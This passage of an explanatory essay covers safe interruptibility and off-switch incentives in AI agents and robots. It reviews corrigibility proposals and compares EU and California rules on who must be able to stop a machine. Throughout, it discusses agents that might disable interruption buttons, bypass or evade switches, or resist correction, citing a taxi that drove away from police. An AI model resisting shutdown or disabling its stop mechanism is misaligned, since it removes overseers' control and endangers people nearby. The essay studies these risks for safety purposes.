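Some learning methods, such as *Q-learning*, are already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next. A similar method called *Sarsa* instead adds the value of the action the robot actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 1 and being carried indoors is worth 0. If people interrupt half the time, Q-learning still uses 1, but Sarsa's average drops towards 0.5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the value of the action the robot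 would have chosen without the interruption.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a software test in which an agent can step on a button that disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent has no reason to step on the button.

The proofs for this approach require the robot to keep exploring, so during learning it must sometimes ignore the stop signal. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, after a million time steps the robot could still ignore the signal at about 7% of steps. Designers can choose a lower figure, but the robot then explores less in the places where people interrupt it. This might be acceptable in a simulator, but not for the emergency stop on a physical robot.

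The safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from being stopped, so it keeps going out in the rain and someone has to keep fetching it. In the off-switch game, a robot learns from being switched off that its action was bad. Ignoring that information is reasonable only if the designers have specified the robot's rewards correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. They leave open how a robot should prepare for a scheduled interruption, such as an hour's shutdown every night.

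### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several newer proposals do not depend on the machine's uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks a small set of goals so that a safety goal always takes priority over the task, however valuable the task is. This guarantees deference in a version of the game with unequal information, but deferring to an unreliable person can reduce the value the robot achieves. In the example with values of +10 and −20, a robot that always waited for someone who was wrong half the time would average 3.5 instead of 7. That loss may be acceptable for a machine that could do serious harm.

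Perez discusses another ranking scheme, by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, which works only if the surrounding equipment can bring the machine to a safe state after it stops. That condition is easy to meet for software on a server but much harder for a humanoid robot in mid-step.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown a machine's main goal and useful work its second. Designers would make the off switch just hard enough to reach that only a dangerously capable machine could get to it, while a less capable one would do the work instead. The machine would have to shut down quickly and without doing damage in the process, which is difficult to specify. People might also undermine the safeguard by restarting the machine with a better-protected switch. Conitzer points out that ordinary off switches have a similar weakness, because people may not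 want to stop a machine that is making them money.

Another approach is to train software to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad objects that such software gives up useful work. In a simple grid game, pressing a button lengthens the run and lets the player collect more coins. The software chooses at random whether to press it, however many extra coins it could collect.

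Other work studies the game within larger systems. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends it to several machines and finds that uncertainty can still make them defer in particular cases. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when a machine should use limited human attention, which is close to the problem Waymo's cars faced during the blackout.

### Delay, unsafe stops and hardware

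In the original game, nothing happens while the robot waits for a person to decide. But during a real wait, a Patriot crew could lose its only chance to intercept a missile, or an F-16 whose pilot has passed out could hit the ground. In cases like these, designers have to decide in advance what the machine will do if nobody answers.

The game also gives shutdown a value of 0, as if stopping did no harm. Suppose its value is −5 instead, perhaps because the robot drops what it is carrying. With the same +10 and −20, waiting is worth 8.5 − 15e, and the error rate below which the robot gains by waiting falls from 18% to 10%. If stopping were as bad as the worst result of acting, the robot would gain nothing by waiting, even for a perfect supervisor. Making the stop safer therefore protects the people nearby and strengthens the robot's incentive to accept it.

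The off-switch game assumes that the robot can bypass its switch. A factory arm with a hard-wired emergency stop can't, but a mobile robot with the same circuit could still drive out of reach of the person trying to press the button, and a humanoid can't rely on hardware alone to stop safely. If such robots begin to plan around people's interventions, their incentives will matter more than a factory arm's.

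## Laws on who must be able to stop a machine

A robot that always obeys a stop command still needs somebody in a position to give one. Lawmakers have tried to ensure this in three ways. California requires an operator at the controls of a moving farm vehicle. The European Union's new machinery law lets the operator leave, as long as a supervisor can follow the machine remotely and stop it. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to give overseers a way to interrupt them, but does not specify where those overseers should be.

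### An operator at the controls

California's farm equipment rule dates from 1977, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. The text, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires all self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, says the operator may also be at another position with the proper controls. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau tells Rice Farming that the rule effectively bars autonomous vehicles from farms with employees.

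Equipment makers have asked the state to change the rule at least twice. In 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the state to exempt self-driving machines that can detect and avoid people. The association argued that these machines were now safe to work beside and would raise farm output. It also complained that the rule would cancel many of the benefits of automation (ISHN, *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation*, 2018). The state denied the petition in 2019.

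Monarch, which makes electric tractors that can run without a driver, asked California to allow them under strict safety guidelines. The company argued that a rule from the 1970s was outdated and ambiguous, according to The Robot Report. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected the petition in June 2022 by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

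Farmworkers' representatives have strongly opposed driverless tractors. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, a newsletter item sympathetic to employers, implies that safety is not their real reason. Protecting jobs may well be one reason, but there is also a good safety argument. Farmworkers crouch, lie down to rest and disappear behind leaves, and dust can obscure a camera's view. Workers have no way to check how well a tractor's sensors detect them in these situations, but they can at least shout to an operator on board.

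The newsletter replies that automation would expose fewer field workers to injuries and heat illness. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the machines are safe for the workers who remain. The founder of Agtonomy, which develops software for farm machines, told Western Livestock Journal that the company operates freely in every other state. Accident figures from those states would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

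The rule still appears to be in force. After the petitions failed, Cal/OSHA proposed its own conditions for driverless equipment, but according to the newsletter, machines in other states already far exceed them. The newsletter mentions commercial models that travel at 8 to 12 mph, so the conditions presumably include a low speed limit.

### A supervisor who can see the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The regulation does not cover weapons or most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It also excludes farm tractors that fall under the EU's tractor law, but it does cover machinery mounted on them.

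Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link through which a person receives information and can give a few orders: to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the link must show completely and accurately where the machine is and what it is doing, and must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

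The safety functions have to work by themselves even when the supervisor gives an order. If a supervisor restarts a machine too soon, it should still not drive into someone. This is a sensible precaution after the Waymo case in Austin, where a remote agent's wrong answer led a car to drive past a school bus.

The regulation requires the link to allow the supervisor's actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. Other provisions forbid anything that impedes stopping, so a manufacturer should probably design the machine to halt automatically if the supervisor loses the picture.

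The emergency stop requirements resemble the factory standards, including that the stop must latch and that the button must serve as a backup to other safeguards. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must work in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

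However, these stopping requirements do not apply to a mobile machine's driving. Instead, an autonomous machine must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both. The regulation therefore does not seem to require manufacturers to fit an emergency button that stops the wheels, though many would fit one anyway.

Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must also stay within their defined task and area, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machines must record data on the safety decisions their software makes, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year. Those records could help investigators find out why a machine did not stop.

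The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association. There is no transition period between the old machinery directive and the new rules.

### A required means of interruption

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). "High-risk" is a legal category that includes some safety components and some sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces.

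The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less.

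Article 14 is the only one of the three designs that explicitly requires an overseer who understands the machine's limitations. The Patriot crews lacked that understanding. Such a requirement is hard to write in a form that an inspector can check, and an overseer who is able to remain aware of a bias may still fail to resist it.

The safe-state wording improves on a bare stop button because it covers machines that are dangerous when they lose power. But Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. For a humanoid robot, a safe state could mean standing, kneeling or lying on the floor, and the maker has to choose.

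Most industrial robots no longer fall directly under Article 14. The original Act would have required some AI safety components in machinery to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list of products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to products on that list. The omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), says that such product laws will in due course incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include human oversight.

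According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission must adopt these additions to machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Some version of Article 14 should therefore cover factory and farm robots from about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, though its wording could change before then.

Other robots may still fall under Article 14 directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products that stayed on the original list. These include medical devices, so a surgical robot could qualify if its AI has a safety function and its product law requires an outside assessment. The date for stand-alone uses such as biometrics is 2 December 2027. A security robot that identified people remotely by their faces could belong to this group. In general, nobody could then act on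 an identification until two competent people had confirmed it separately.

### One sprayer under three laws

Suppose a purpose-built orchard sprayer is blowing pesticide as it drives between rows of trees at 2 metres per second. A worker steps out 5 metres ahead. The sprayer brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its sensors react in 0.2 seconds. An operator on board reacts in 1.5 seconds. A remote supervisor takes 2.72 seconds to react, the average from the driving studies, and the link adds 0.3 seconds. The last column treats Article 14 as if it applied to the sprayer by itself.

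| What goes wrong | California's rule | Machinery Regulation | Article 14 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker steps out | Attentive operator stops 1 m short | Sensors stop the sprayer 3.6 m short | Depends on the maker's design |
| The sensors miss a worker lying in long grass | Operator may see the worker | Supervisor gets no alert and may not be looking | Overseer should know of this weakness but may not be looking |
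| The radio link fails | Operator can still stop the sprayer | Sprayer must not keep operating | No specific rule |
| The wheels stop but the nozzles keep spraying | Operator can shut them off | Maker must provide an immediate way to stop spraying | Depends on the meaning of "safe state" |

The remote supervisor could not prevent the first accident, because the sprayer would cover more than 6 metres before the brakes came on. The supervisor is more useful after the sprayer has stopped, when someone has to decide whether the obstacle is a branch or a person. An operator on board also has little margin, because if they first spent one second looking back at the nozzles, the sprayer would reach the worker just as the brakes engaged.

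The second row is the best argument for California's rule. The strength of that argument depends on how often the sensors miss someone an operator would have seen, which the rule gives manufacturers no reason to find out.

A speed limit helps no matter who is in charge. At 12 mph, the sprayer would need about 8 metres to stop even if its sensors worked perfectly, so it would hit the worker. At 8 mph, it would stop about a metre short.

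### Counting incidents in which nothing stopped the machine

Perez tried to measure how often anyone or anything stops a harmful AI system. The AI Incident Database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 from the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

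There was no stop in 972 of the incidents, or about 80%. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers made 209 of the 241 stops, and a technical cut-off worked in real time in only 32. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, one was possible but missing. Usually the gap was a lack of legal authority, but for physical harm, 51 of the 64 gaps were technical.

That finding seems relevant to robots, but only nine of the 51 cases involved them. Another 15 involved vehicles, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly over self-harm or bad medical advice. The rest included navigation apps and missile defence. The result for physical machines is therefore based on a few dozen incidents at most.

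In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. They would have agreed in about 63% by chance, because most incidents had no stop. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases, and there is no agreement figure for whether a gap was legal or technical. Perez resolved disagreements under fixed rules and personally decided those involving physical harm or highly autonomous systems. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correcting because both models had made the same mistake.

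The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, and so records no stop in the case of a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one ran into a child in 2016. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its tests in 2018, which came after its car had killed Elaine Herzberg. Both decisions came too late to interrupt the collision, though they may have prevented further injuries.

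The 80% is also not the rate at which stops fail, because when a light curtain halts a robot arm before it touches anyone, there is usually no incident to report. If 1,000 incidents reached the database, 200 of them stopped, and another 9,000 stops prevented harm without being recorded, the true success rate would be 92%. Perez acknowledges that stops that prevent harm are less likely to be recorded, though the database includes some near misses.

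The off-switch game is about machines that resist being stopped, but such machines hardly appear in the data. Perez found two cases, a Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022 and a chatbot whose operators' first corrections failed. The taxi's departure is weak evidence of resistance, since a car can drive off without any plan to avoid being stopped.

### Seven binding laws out of forty

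Perez also examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contained a binding stop requirement. Three of them, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provided a way to stop a system in operation. Under one South Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated institution supports it.

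Perez's count understates the law that applies to robots because it leaves out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. The forty do not include California's tractor rule or the Machinery Regulation, although both contain binding requirements about stopping. The survey is better evidence about chatbots and software agents, which older machine safety law does not cover.

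Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls part of an AI system to maintain a working means of stopping it. Regulators could order them to use it in an emergency. Perez also proposes that the system's software should be unable to judge whether a valid command applies to it or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. This is close to Carey's argument for a separate shutdown module.

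The proposal most relevant to robots would put a clearly marked manual control on any physical equipment that an AI agent operates. Anyone present could use it to trigger a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. This would close the apparent gap in the EU's rules on driving. A worker in the path of a sprayer could not safely reach a button mounted on it, but a colleague might. The button would also help if the machine had trapped someone.

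Perez would also let an agency order computing companies to interrupt a dangerous system. Such orders need more caution with vehicles. If Wuhan's taxis stopped because they lost contact with their servers, an order to cut off a fleet could have the same result. Perez wants the companies involved to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. For a robot fleet, that plan should include where each machine will stop.

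### The case against prescribing a human role

California requires a tractor to have an operator at the controls, as Uber's test car in Tempe did. This rule is easy to enforce, but it can't ensure that the operator pays attention.

Putting someone on the machine also exposes them to its dangers. The Machinery Regulation requires protective structures on ride-on machines that might roll over, and filtered cabs or equivalent protection on ride-on machines that mainly spray hazardous substances. A driverless sprayer exposes no rider to rollovers or spray. If its sensors are also better than an operator at avoiding other workers, California's rule makes the orchard more dangerous.

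Without good evidence about the sensors, an operator is a reasonable precaution, and the Standards Board had some grounds for refusing to rely on manufacturers' assurances. A better rule would specify what evidence would be enough. For example, the state could use dummies to test whether a sprayer stops for a person crouching in dust or lying in long grass. If the sprayer stopped in all of 3,000 varied tests, the state could be about 95% confident that it would fail to stop for fewer than one person in 1,000 under similar conditions.

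A company that relies on remote supervisors could test them too, by sending unannounced alerts during ordinary shifts and recording how many they answer in time. The Machinery Regulation's section on supervision sets no response time and no limit on how many machines a person may supervise, so a manufacturer could comply with it using a supervisor who is usually looking at another machine. California could keep its operator rule as the default and waive it for machines and supervisors that pass testing.
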